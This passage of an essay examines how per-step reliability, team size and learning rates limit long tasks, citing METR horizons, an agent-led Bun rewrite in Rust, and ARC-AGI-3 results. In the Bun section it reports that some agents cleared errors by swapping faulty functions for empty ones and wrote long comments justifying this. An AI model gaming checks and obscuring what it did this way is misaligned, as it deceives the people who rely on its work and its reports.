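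The total also depends on what counts as a part. An airliner carries many computers, and if each of their transistors counted separately, the aircraft would have billions of parts instead of millions. Simon admits that the choice of a smallest unit is somewhat arbitrary. He suggests looking at how strongly the parts interact. That is closer to what a designer needs to know, which is how many other parts have to change when one does and what happens to the rest when one fails.

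### When one weak part spoils the whole

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which a single failure can ruin the product. He named it after the O-ring, a rubber seal that failed and caused the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Leaving out equipment, the model is:

output = B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here B is the output if nothing goes wrong, and each q is the quality of one worker's task, from 0 to 1. If a product requires 100 tasks and every worker achieves a quality of 0.98, output is 13 per cent of the maximum. At a quality of 0.99, it is 37 per cent, so an improvement of about 1 per cent in each worker's quality nearly triples output. With only ten tasks, the same improvement raises output from 82 to 90 per cent. Small differences in quality therefore matter much more in large systems.

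Because workers' qualities are multiplied together, a good worker is also more valuable alongside other good workers. Replacing a worker of quality 0.5 with one of quality 1 doubles output in any company, but doubling adds more when output is already high. Kremer concluded that highly skilled people would tend to work together.

Ability can also reduce the number of steps. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, illustrates this with a puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles an hour, while a fly shuttles between them at 15. One can find the distance the fly travels by adding up an endless series of ever shorter trips, or by noticing that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. On a large project, the effects of a poor plan and poor execution multiply. If a programmer's plan has twice as many steps as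 necessary and each step takes twice as long as it should, the project takes four times as long.

The same happens with errors. A plan with 100 steps, each with a 99.75 per cent chance of success, works 78 per cent of the time, while a plan with 200 steps at 99.5 per cent each works 37 per cent of the time. The essay offers this as a way of thinking about talent and has no data on real projects. It also points out that ability doesn't help much when something else limits the speed of the work. A crane operator cannot lift faster than the crane, and an AI researcher may have to wait weeks for a model to finish training.

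### Why large teams and tightly connected designs slow down

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, became known for warning that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New staff have to learn the project from the people already working on it, and everyone has more colleagues to consult. Among n people, the number of possible pairs is:

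n(n − 1)/2

Five people form 10 pairs, ten people form 45, and 50 people form 1,225.

Suppose each member of a team works 40 hours a week and spends one of them with each colleague. Ten people have 310 hours left in total for their own work, and 20 people have 420. But 30 people have 330, and 40 people have 40, because each of them spends 39 hours talking. If the 40 people instead form eight teams of five, and one person from each team meets the other seven representatives, the number of pairs that have to talk falls from 780 to 108. That leaves 1,384 hours for work. This arrangement works only if the teams have little to settle with one another, so the project must first be divided into largely independent parts.

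Connections between parts can similarly slow a design's improvement. In a 2011 model by James McNerney, Doyne Farmer and colleagues, an engineer changes one part of a product, which forces changes in every part linked to it. The engineer keeps the new design only if it costs less. In the simplest version, each affected part gets a random new cost between 0 and 1. Once a part's cost is down to 0.1, a random redesign has a one in ten chance of costing no more than that. If a change affects three such parts, the chance that none of them ends up costing more is one in a thousand.

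When each change affects d parts, the cost eventually falls in proportion to:

(number of attempts)^(−1/d)

Halving the cost then takes 2^d times as many attempts in total. That is twice as many if each part stands alone, eight times if each change affects three parts, and 1,024 times if it affects ten. If some parts have more links than others, the part that improves most slowly eventually accounts for most of the cost.

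The formula has the same shape as the experience curve. With d = 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by 21 per cent. If attempts rise in step with production, this is almost the same as the 20 per cent in the earlier example of Wright's law. The model offers one explanation of why some products get cheaper faster than others. However, real engineers don't choose new designs at random, and two analysts could disagree about which parts are linked.

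### How reliability limits the length of a task

A task with many steps resembles one of Tempus's watches if any mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, an attempt survives n steps with probability p^n. To find the length that half of all attempts survive, set p^n to 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Steps that half of attempts survive |
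|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that progress in AI can therefore look slower than it is. If success per step rises from 99 to 99.5 and then to 99.75 per cent, the length of task roughly doubles each time, but the second gain in accuracy is half the first, so scores on a benchmark of short questions would flatten out.

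Checking each step can make much longer tasks possible. Suppose a test catches every mistake and allows one more try. A step with a 99 per cent chance of success then fails only once in 10,000 times, and half of all attempts get through about 6,900 steps, compared with 69 without the test and retry. If the test misses one mistake in ten, half get through only about 640. Nearly all the remaining failures are mistakes the test missed, so a better test would help more than a third try.

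### Do errors lead to more errors?

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, it received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

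Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. With a steady accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns. Larger models completed more turns without a mistake, although the smaller ones could already do each step.

Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with an artificial one that contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The larger that share was, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even the largest models, which were almost perfect after a record without errors, got worse when the record contained them. The researchers suggest this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors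 is likely to continue with more errors.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn without referring to old answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason this way, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

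The researchers then gave models many words in a single turn and recorded the longest list they could add up with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step were equally likely to succeed, these results would imply per-step accuracies of about 99.99, 99.95 and 99.81 per cent. GPT-5's per-step accuracy would then be less than 0.2 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its list was 18 times as long.

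Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and an ordinary calculator does it without error. The scoring also gave no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake. The experiment is good evidence that a model can fail at a long task even when it knows exactly how to do it, but not of how often this happens in real projects.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

METR's time horizon gives some evidence about more realistic work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Success would then decay like a radioactive substance, with the 50 per cent horizon, h, as its half-life:

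P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot do two days' work just by repeating the process. If it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work and the same chance on Tuesday, it has only a 25 per cent chance of finishing both.

If the failure rate is constant, the 80 per cent horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes at 80 per cent and 59 minutes at 50 per cent, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much less well. METR's first estimate, on its older set of tasks, was 27 minutes at 80 per cent and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent, a ratio of about 0.09. With a constant failure rate, the 80 per cent horizon would have been 93 minutes.

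One possible explanation is that the risk falls as a task goes on. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may fail early, while one that has understood them has a good chance of finishing. The simplest way to allow for this is to add an exponent, k:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The risk is constant when k = 1 and falls over time when k is below 1. The ratio of the two horizons is 0.32^(1/k). In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate after a new analysis found k below 1 for every model. The typical k was about 0.6 for models, which gives a ratio of 0.15, and about 0.37 for people, which gives 0.05. People's chances of success therefore fall more slowly on very long tasks.

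A ratio of 0.09 would require a k of about 0.48, between the two. But the fitted k for Claude Opus 4.5 was similar to that of other AI models, which left Ord "pretty puzzled". He suspects the mismatch is noise, because METR has few tasks of any given length and the estimates for a single model are uncertain.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce the gap. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within each task, but an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 40 hours on the rest. Overall, its 50 per cent horizon is about 140 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon is about 22 minutes, a ratio of 0.15. Nearly all the early failures are on hard tasks, so the attempts that last longer are mostly at easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

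Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the usual kinds, however precise, cannot show whether the risk of failure rises or falls within a task. Even a curve that seems to show a falling risk can come from tasks in which the risk rises. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the risk per minute is constant within a task, doing a one-hour task twice is as hard as doing a similar two-hour task once. The ordinary horizon should then be four times as long as the horizon for succeeding four times out of four. A 2026 study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times as long, so agents repeat their successes more often than a constant risk predicts.

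Zhao's own analysis of METR's repeated attempts found no clear sign of a falling risk in any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, including GPT-5, the results suggest a rising risk. This could mean that mistakes build up, as in the experiment with running totals, or that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. The result depends on attempts being independent and on tasks being equally varied at every length, which the data cannot confirm. It disappears in the newer data when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people completing. Zhao, the sole author, states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

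There is good evidence that newer models fail less often, but much weaker evidence that they have become better at keeping a long task on course. Ord notes that k has changed little between model generations, and that longer horizons came from a lower risk of failure at every stage. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models worked correctly for longer but were no less affected by their earlier mistakes unless they reasoned before answering.

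### How AI agents rewrote a large program

Some AI agents have nevertheless completed projects far beyond the 16 hours that METR could reliably measure in May 2026. That month, Jarred Sumner used a group of them to rewrite Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig and kept crashing because of memory errors. Sumner wanted it in Rust, a language that detects many such errors before a program runs. The agents took 11 days to do work that *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates would have taken a small team of engineers a year.

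Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and makes the Claude models he used, so he has an interest in the project's success, but he describes its failures in detail. The work involved a good deal of human supervision. He first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448, and spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and changing the agents' instructions.

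For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the new code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Another agent then corrected the mistakes. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and at their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

The agents soon interfered with one another's work. Two minutes into the full translation, one ran a command that set aside unfinished changes, another brought some back, and a third deleted unsaved changes. These commands disrupted unfinished work, much as phone calls disrupted Tempus's. Sumner banned them and divided the agents among four separate copies of the project, with 16 agents in each. Each agent then saved its own files as it finished them, much as Hora completed his sub-assemblies.

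None of the new code worked at first, and the agents found about 16,000 errors when Sumner had them try to turn it into a working program. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify such workarounds. Sumner therefore told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it. The agents then ran Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and by 14 May the tests passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

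The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found in July that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was already running the new version of Bun, apparently on millions of devices. Bun had not yet published that version as a regular release.

Bun was an unusually suitable project for agents. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, the agents could translate it file by file, and the same tests worked in either language. Mistakes were common, but the compiler, the reviewers or the tests caught many of them before they could ruin the whole program. A team designing a new product would have to decide what the product should do, without a finished version to check every decision against.

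The project also has a small feedback loop of the kind that could produce compounding gains. Sumner's agents worked through Claude Code, which runs on Bun, so they were improving software they used. Sumner expected fewer crashes as a result, but he gives no evidence that the new version helps agents write the next program faster.

### More code, but few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines whether AI tools help ordinary projects as much. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete (which suggests code as the developer types), agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the estimated effect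 of adopting all three.

| Activity | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Requests to add changes to a project | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Published releases | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at each stage between writing code and publishing a program. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well AI output can replace that work, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to infinity (perfectly). They estimate a value of 0.25, which means that AI output cannot easily replace it.

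For illustration, suppose a release depends equally on code, X, and human review, H. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, the standard formula is:

output = ((X^(−3) + H^(−3))/2)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26, because the same people still have to review the code. Doubling both code and review would double output. In this model, as in Kremer's, improving one part of a process helps less if the other parts stay the same.

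The study is not a randomised experiment, so its estimates could be skewed if developers adopt an AI tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to tools that do not use AI, and their estimate for autocomplete can be compared with earlier field experiments. Counting releases also misses improvements in quality, and most of the data come from public projects, which leaves out much of the software that companies write for their own use.

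Sumner avoided much of the human bottleneck because the tests and AI reviewers did most of the checking. Other projects could do the same, but few have a million checks ready or an older version to copy. Better tests and reviewers might therefore increase the number of releases more than faster code-writing would.

Publishing more software doesn't guarantee that people will use more of it. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. More new apps appeared after mid-2025, especially on Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have had time to find them, but the data don't show which.

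## Does past learning make new skills quicker to learn?

People who join a software project, with or without AI tools, have to learn how it works before they can contribute much. Past learning could shorten that delay in two ways. It can give them a head start, though only in related subjects, as Spanish does for someone learning Italian. It can also make them faster at learning, which could help with everything they learn later. For example, someone who has studied several languages may have found better ways to memorise vocabulary, and so make faster progress in Japanese too.

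### How monkeys learned to learn

In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys hundreds of small problems of the same type. In each problem, a monkey chose between two objects, one of which had food under it. The food stayed with the same object for several trials, even when the objects swapped sides, and then Harlow introduced a new pair. The first choice in each problem was a guess, so the second choice showed whether the monkey had learned from the first.

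*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews the results. The monkeys' second choice was right 52 per cent of the time on the first eight problems, barely better than chance, and more than 90 per cent of the time on the last 112 of the 344 problems. Harlow called this acquired ability a learning set. *Learning set formation and conceptualization* (Thomas, 2012) quotes his definition: "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters".

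The objects were new in each problem, so the monkeys could not know the answers in advance. They carried over a way of using the first trial. They could solve every problem by staying with an object that had food under it and switching from one that did not. Medin doubts that they needed such an abstract rule. He thinks they may have learned to respond to their own expectation of a reward, which could guide them in the same way whatever the objects looked like.

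What the monkeys practised on mattered as much as how long they practised. In one experiment, 2,000 trials on the same six problems gave monkeys no advantage on new ones. In another, monkeys trained with just four objects, but in every pairing and with the food under either one, and they did very well on new objects at once. A monkey can memorise the answers to six fixed problems, but when the right answer keeps changing, it has to use the latest result. Past learning can also do harm. Squirrel monkeys were slower to form a learning set after 3,000 trials in an experiment that rewarded half their choices at random.

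The monkeys' improvement soon approached a limit. No learner can know which object hides the food before the first trial, so even a perfect learner can only be sure of choosing correctly from the second trial on. The monkeys' error rate on the second trial fell from 48 per cent to under 10 per cent, which left little to gain from further practice on problems of this type.

### Practice on a single skill

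People who practise one skill improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Two formulas describe this pattern:

power law: time = a + bN^(−r)

exponential law: time = a + be^(−rN)

Here N is the number of practice trials, a is the fastest time the person could ever reach, b is the time that practice can save, and r controls how fast the person improves. In the exponential law, each trial removes the same percentage of the time that practice could still save. In the power law, that percentage shrinks with practice, and at the hundredth trial it is a tenth of what it was at the tenth.

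In 1981 the psychologists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom compared the formulas on 15 experiments, and the power law, which became known as the power law of practice, fitted better every time. But *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) explains that they had averaged the participants' data in each experiment. When Andrew Heathcote and colleagues fitted each person's data separately in 2000, using 17 data sets, the exponential law fitted better for most people.

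Averaging people's results can produce a power law that describes none of them. Suppose two learners start out taking the same time on a task, and with each session one halves their time while the other cuts it by 10 per cent. Their average time falls by 30 per cent in the first session but by only about 10 per cent in the eleventh, because by then the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain. The rate of learning appears to fall, even though each person's rate is constant.

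*Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* (2026), which tracks Chinese pupils practising musical pitches, has a similar problem. Average accuracy rose from 65.6 per cent on the first attempt to 70.4 on the fifth and 72.7 on the thirtieth. Only about one in eight practice records reached thirty attempts, so part of the late gain may reflect who kept practising.

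Evans and colleagues found that many learning curves also start with a delay. Progress is slow, then speeds up, then slows again near the limit. This can happen when people stop working out an answer and start remembering it. In one task, participants had to check sums such as F + 9 = O by counting nine letters on from F. After enough repetitions they remembered the answer, and their times dropped sharply. Improvement does accelerate at that point, but only once, and it brings the learner closer to a fixed limit. Remembering that F + 9 = O also doesn't help with G + 7. Practice on one task can therefore contribute to lasting acceleration only if some of what people learn carries over to other tasks.

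### Do abler students learn faster?

If past learning made people faster learners, students who start a course ahead should also improve more with each exercise. Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues tested this in a 2023 paper, *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. They used 1.3 million observations of more than 6,000 students in 27 sets of data from online courses in mathematics, science and languages, from elementary school to college. In outline, their model is:

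ln(p / (1 − p)) = starting level + learning rate × number of practice opportunities

Here p is the chance of a correct answer. The left-hand side, called the log odds, increases more when p rises from 90 to 95 per cent than when it rises from 50 to 55. The full model also allows for some skills being harder than others.

After lectures or reading, the students began practice with an average accuracy of about 65 per cent. Those in the lower half started at about 55 per cent and those in the upper half at about 75 per cent. But the students improved at very similar rates, typically by about 0.1 log odds, or 2.5 percentage points, per practice opportunity.

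At that rate, a student who starts at 55 per cent needs about 12 opportunities to reach 80 per cent, while one who starts at 75 per cent needs about three. A teacher who saw only how soon each student reached 80 per cent would conclude that the second learns four times as fast. On this evidence, much of what looks like quick learning comes from knowing more at the start.

In *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali repeated the analysis with more than 15,000 students on six topics in school geometry. Starting levels again varied widely. The learning rates of students at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by 3 to 26 per cent of the average rate, depending on the topic. All three researchers work for Carnegie Learning, which makes the software the students used. They warn that the model is new and estimated some quantities poorly.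 The model also pulls each student's estimated rate towards the average, which can hide some real differences.

In *Learning Rate Differences Exist*, Justin Skycak criticizes *An astonishing regularity*. He points out that students at the 75th percentile in the original study learned about twice as fast as those at the 25th, measured in log odds, and 1.5 times as fast in percentage points. A twofold difference would matter a great deal over years of schooling. In the replication, however, even the topic with the widest spread implies a ratio of only about 1.3.

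Skycak's other objection, in *Critique of Paper*, is harder to answer. The model measures learning only from the start of practice, so anything a student learned from the lecture counts as part of the starting level. One student might understand most of a topic from the explanation and need little practice, while another understands hardly any of it and needs a lot, yet their calculated learning rates could be the same. The results are therefore good evidence about practice with immediate feedback, but they cannot show that people learn equally fast from a book or a lecture.

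People may differ in how well they retain what they learn. *Estimating time-related decline from mathematics platform logs* (2026) estimated how quickly 2,108 students forgot material between sessions. The rate at the 75th percentile was about 33 times the rate at the 25th. These estimates are rough because they rely on as few as eight return visits per student.

*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025), a study of college chemistry, examined whether knowing more mathematics helps students learn chemistry faster. Students with weaker mathematics started lower on chemistry topics that use a lot of it. But across more than 612,000 interactions with the course software, students' learning rates hardly depended on how much mathematics they knew. Those who knew more kept their head start, but everyone gained about as much from each new exercise.

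### Schooling raises test scores

School might still improve learning in ways that a single course does not show. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets on more than 600,000 people to estimate how much an extra year of education raises intelligence test scores. People with higher scores tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate the effect. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used three kinds of study designed to avoid this.

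| Comparison | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|
| People with similar earlier test scores who stayed in school for different lengths of time | about 1.2 IQ points |
| People before and after a government raised the school-leaving age | about 2.1 IQ points |
| Children of almost the same age on either side of the cut-off for starting school | about 5.2 IQ points |

A gain of two points would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The second comparison is especially useful because students did not choose the change in the law. The third measures children while they are still at school, and part of its larger effect may fade later.

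Higher scores need not mean faster learning, since most IQ tests measure what people can already do. In a 2015 study of older Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11, Ritchie and colleagues found that education improved particular skills rather than the general factor g. That looks more like head starts in particular areas than a general increase in learning speed. But some of those skills, such as reading and arithmetic, help with so many subjects that the distinction matters less in practice.

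### The burden of knowledge

As a field grows, newcomers also have more to learn before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. In his data on American patents, inventors' age at first patent rose by a little over half a year per decade, and they became less likely to switch technical fields.

Jones found a larger change among Nobel laureates and great inventors. The average age at which they did their most important work rose by about six years over the twentieth century, partly because the population had become older. After allowing for that, Jones estimated that innovators at the end of the century began producing major ideas about eight years later than those at the beginning. Eight more years of preparation would take up a fifth of the career of someone who would otherwise have been productive from 23 to 63.

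Specialisation reduces how much each person has to learn, but a project then needs more people, who have to understand one another well enough to combine their work. Better explanations can shorten the training. For example, the periodic table lets a chemistry student predict an unfamiliar element's behaviour from that of its neighbours, without having to learn about every element. Jones's figures suggest that in technology as a whole, such shortcuts have not kept up with the growth in what there is to learn. But some of the delay may have other causes, such as longer degree courses that teach little of what inventors need.

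### What Go players learned from a machine

Go is a rare case in which experienced people suddenly got a much better teacher. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Strong Go programs became widely available over the next few years, and professionals began training with them.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a later Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. Move quality changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victory. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves became better. A separate study by Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found the greatest improvement early in the game and among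 younger players.

The early moves are the easiest to memorise from a program, so part of the gain probably comes from memorising its moves. But players can also use a program to find out within seconds which move was a mistake, something they might once have argued about for days. That should speed up learning, although neither study measured whether beginners now reach professional strength sooner.

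Better human players did not in turn help to produce better Go programs, because DeepMind had already stopped needing them. Its AlphaGo Zero of 2017 learned without any human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It played 4.9 million games against itself to reach that level, whereas a person who played ten games a day for 40 years would play about 146,000.

### Training and learning within a task

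AlphaGo Zero learned in days, but it needed a great many games to do so. Its sample efficiency was therefore low. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Other early game-playing systems were also inefficient in this sense. In 2015 DeepMind's Atari player trained for the equivalent of about 38 days on each video game, while the human tester it competed with had practised for about two hours. By 2021 a system called EfficientZero could beat typical human scores on a set of Atari games after two hours of play, though it still had to learn each game from scratch.

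Language models learn in two ways. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to make it better at predicting text or solving problems. After release the weights usually stay fixed, but the model can still learn from information in its input. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can play it, but it loses the rules when the conversation ends unless a program saves them. Harlow's monkeys learned in both ways with the same brain. They used the first trial of a problem to solve the second, which was learning within a task, and they got better at doing this over hundreds of problems, which was closer to training.

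People and machines differ most in training. Children hear or read fewer than about 100 million words by age 13. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times 100 million.

The comparison makes children look more efficient than they are in some ways. They also learn from sight, touch and conversation, with a brain shaped by evolution, and no 13-year-old can write software or answer questions in more than 100 languages. Models need far less text to learn grammar alone. In 2023, researchers entering the BabyLM Challenge trained models on no more than 100 million words. The winning models did better on the challenge's tests than some models trained on trillions of words.

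Developers are running short of new text, so they have reason to use it more efficiently. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how far extra computing power could make up for a lack of data. They trained several models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, used much stronger safeguards against memorising the text, and combined the models' predictions. They estimated that this could match the usual method with about a fifth of the data. Closing a 270,000-fold gap would take seven or eight such improvements in succession. The method also uses more computing power, so a gain in sample efficiency can be a loss in algorithmic efficiency.

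### Learning after release

A model that could keep changing its weights after release might build on its experience as a person does. The main obstacle is that new learning tends to damage old knowledge. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on general questions it had been able to answer before. With ordinary training, its score on those questions fell by 89 per cent. When they changed only the small part of the model's memory that the new facts used most, the model learned just as much and its score fell by only 11 per cent.

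Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT built a system called SEAL in 2025 to try to improve how a model learns. SEAL reads a passage, writes its own study notes, trains on them and then answers questions without seeing the passage again. When the model trained on the passage alone, it answered 33.5 per cent of questions correctly. After the researchers rewarded it for writing notes that led to better answers, it reached 47 per cent on new passages. Like the monkeys, it had learned a method it could apply to new material. But when it studied many passages in a row, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

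Most systems in use avoid this problem by keeping written notes instead of changing their weights. The notes can help with later steps of the same task, and a test published in 2026 measured how much they help.

### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to measure how efficiently a player acquires new skills, which is his idea of intelligence. The test consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones. Like Chollet's earlier ARC puzzles, the games require only basic knowledge, and they contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

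For each level a player completes, the score depends on the number of actions:

level score = (h / a)², with h / a limited to 1.15

Here a is the player's number of actions and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level on their first try. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a player can't make up for an unfinished level by playing the others unusually well.

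*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficiency in actions as efficiency in learning, but the count includes actions used to carry out the solution as well as those used to find out the rules. If a level takes 20 actions for someone who already knows what to do and 30 for a typical first-time player, the first-time player uses ten actions to learn. A model that finished in 25 would need half as many actions to learn, but its total would be only 17 per cent lower.

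These rules count only moves, not thinking time. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a model can reason for hours between two moves. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game the player needs, but not the time, electricity or money used to apply that experience.

The human baseline describes successful players rather than the average person, because the baseline for each level uses only people who completed that level. When ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. Many of the other attempts failed.

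### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and lets them carry forward notes they select.

That is a rise of more than a hundredfold in six months, mostly because models understood more games, rather than because they gradually used fewer moves in each. It does not mean that they learned a hundred times as fast. ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times as many actions as the median person. A model that worked out every game just inside that limit would have scored about 4 per cent, so a score of 0.5 per cent means that the early models finished hardly any levels, however many actions they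 had. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that newer models tend to do either very badly or about as well as people. Once a model understands how a game works, it usually needs no more actions than a person does.

On a second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, Astra's best score was 99.9 per cent. This harness uses OpenAI's own memory-management tools. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, whereas the Standard harness keeps only the visible notes. The table shows the scores at each reasoning-effort setting.

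| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's 62.7 per cent in that harness is still about eight times Sol's score.

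But the article's title exaggerates. The adapter manages memory and does not contain strategies for these games, so the model still has to work out the rules. The difference between the harnesses suggests that Astra could learn most of the games it failed on the Standard harness, but lost track of what it had learned. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models because every model gets the same interface, but the adapter is closer to a fair test for comparing Astra with people, since people remember what they were just thinking without having to write it down.

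When people design a harness for particular games, some of the learning behind the score is theirs rather than the model's. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built such a harness after working with three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* claims that perception, rather than planning, governs performance on the test. ARC Prize, however, took the 97.1 per cent as evidence that models could already see the games well enough and lacked a strategy, though a result from one game cannot settle this for the others.

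In the adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve new environments. ARC Prize had wrongly predicted that models would need far more exploration than people even after the models began solving the games.

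Astra's notes help explain how it used so few moves. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game, reused them on later levels and added to them as new rules appeared. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding a path, then wrote others for combat and for predicting the guards' movements.

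The model is efficient only in the number of moves it makes, and a person still learns these games for less money. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost 18,817 dollars for 55 games, or about 342 dollars each, and most of that went on reasoning, which the score does not measure. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly 13 dollars per game they attempted, before small bonuses.

The score also doesn't account for training. ARC Prize believes that developers' training data covered its two earlier tests so thoroughly that models could partly rely on familiarity. One of Google's models used the correct colour code for the puzzles although nobody had told it the code. To reduce this risk, the designers made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, but outsiders cannot check what OpenAI trained Astra on. If training included many similar games, part of the score reflects prior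 knowledge, which Chollet's formula would count against the model. The games are also simpler than most real work because they have fixed rules and a definite end.

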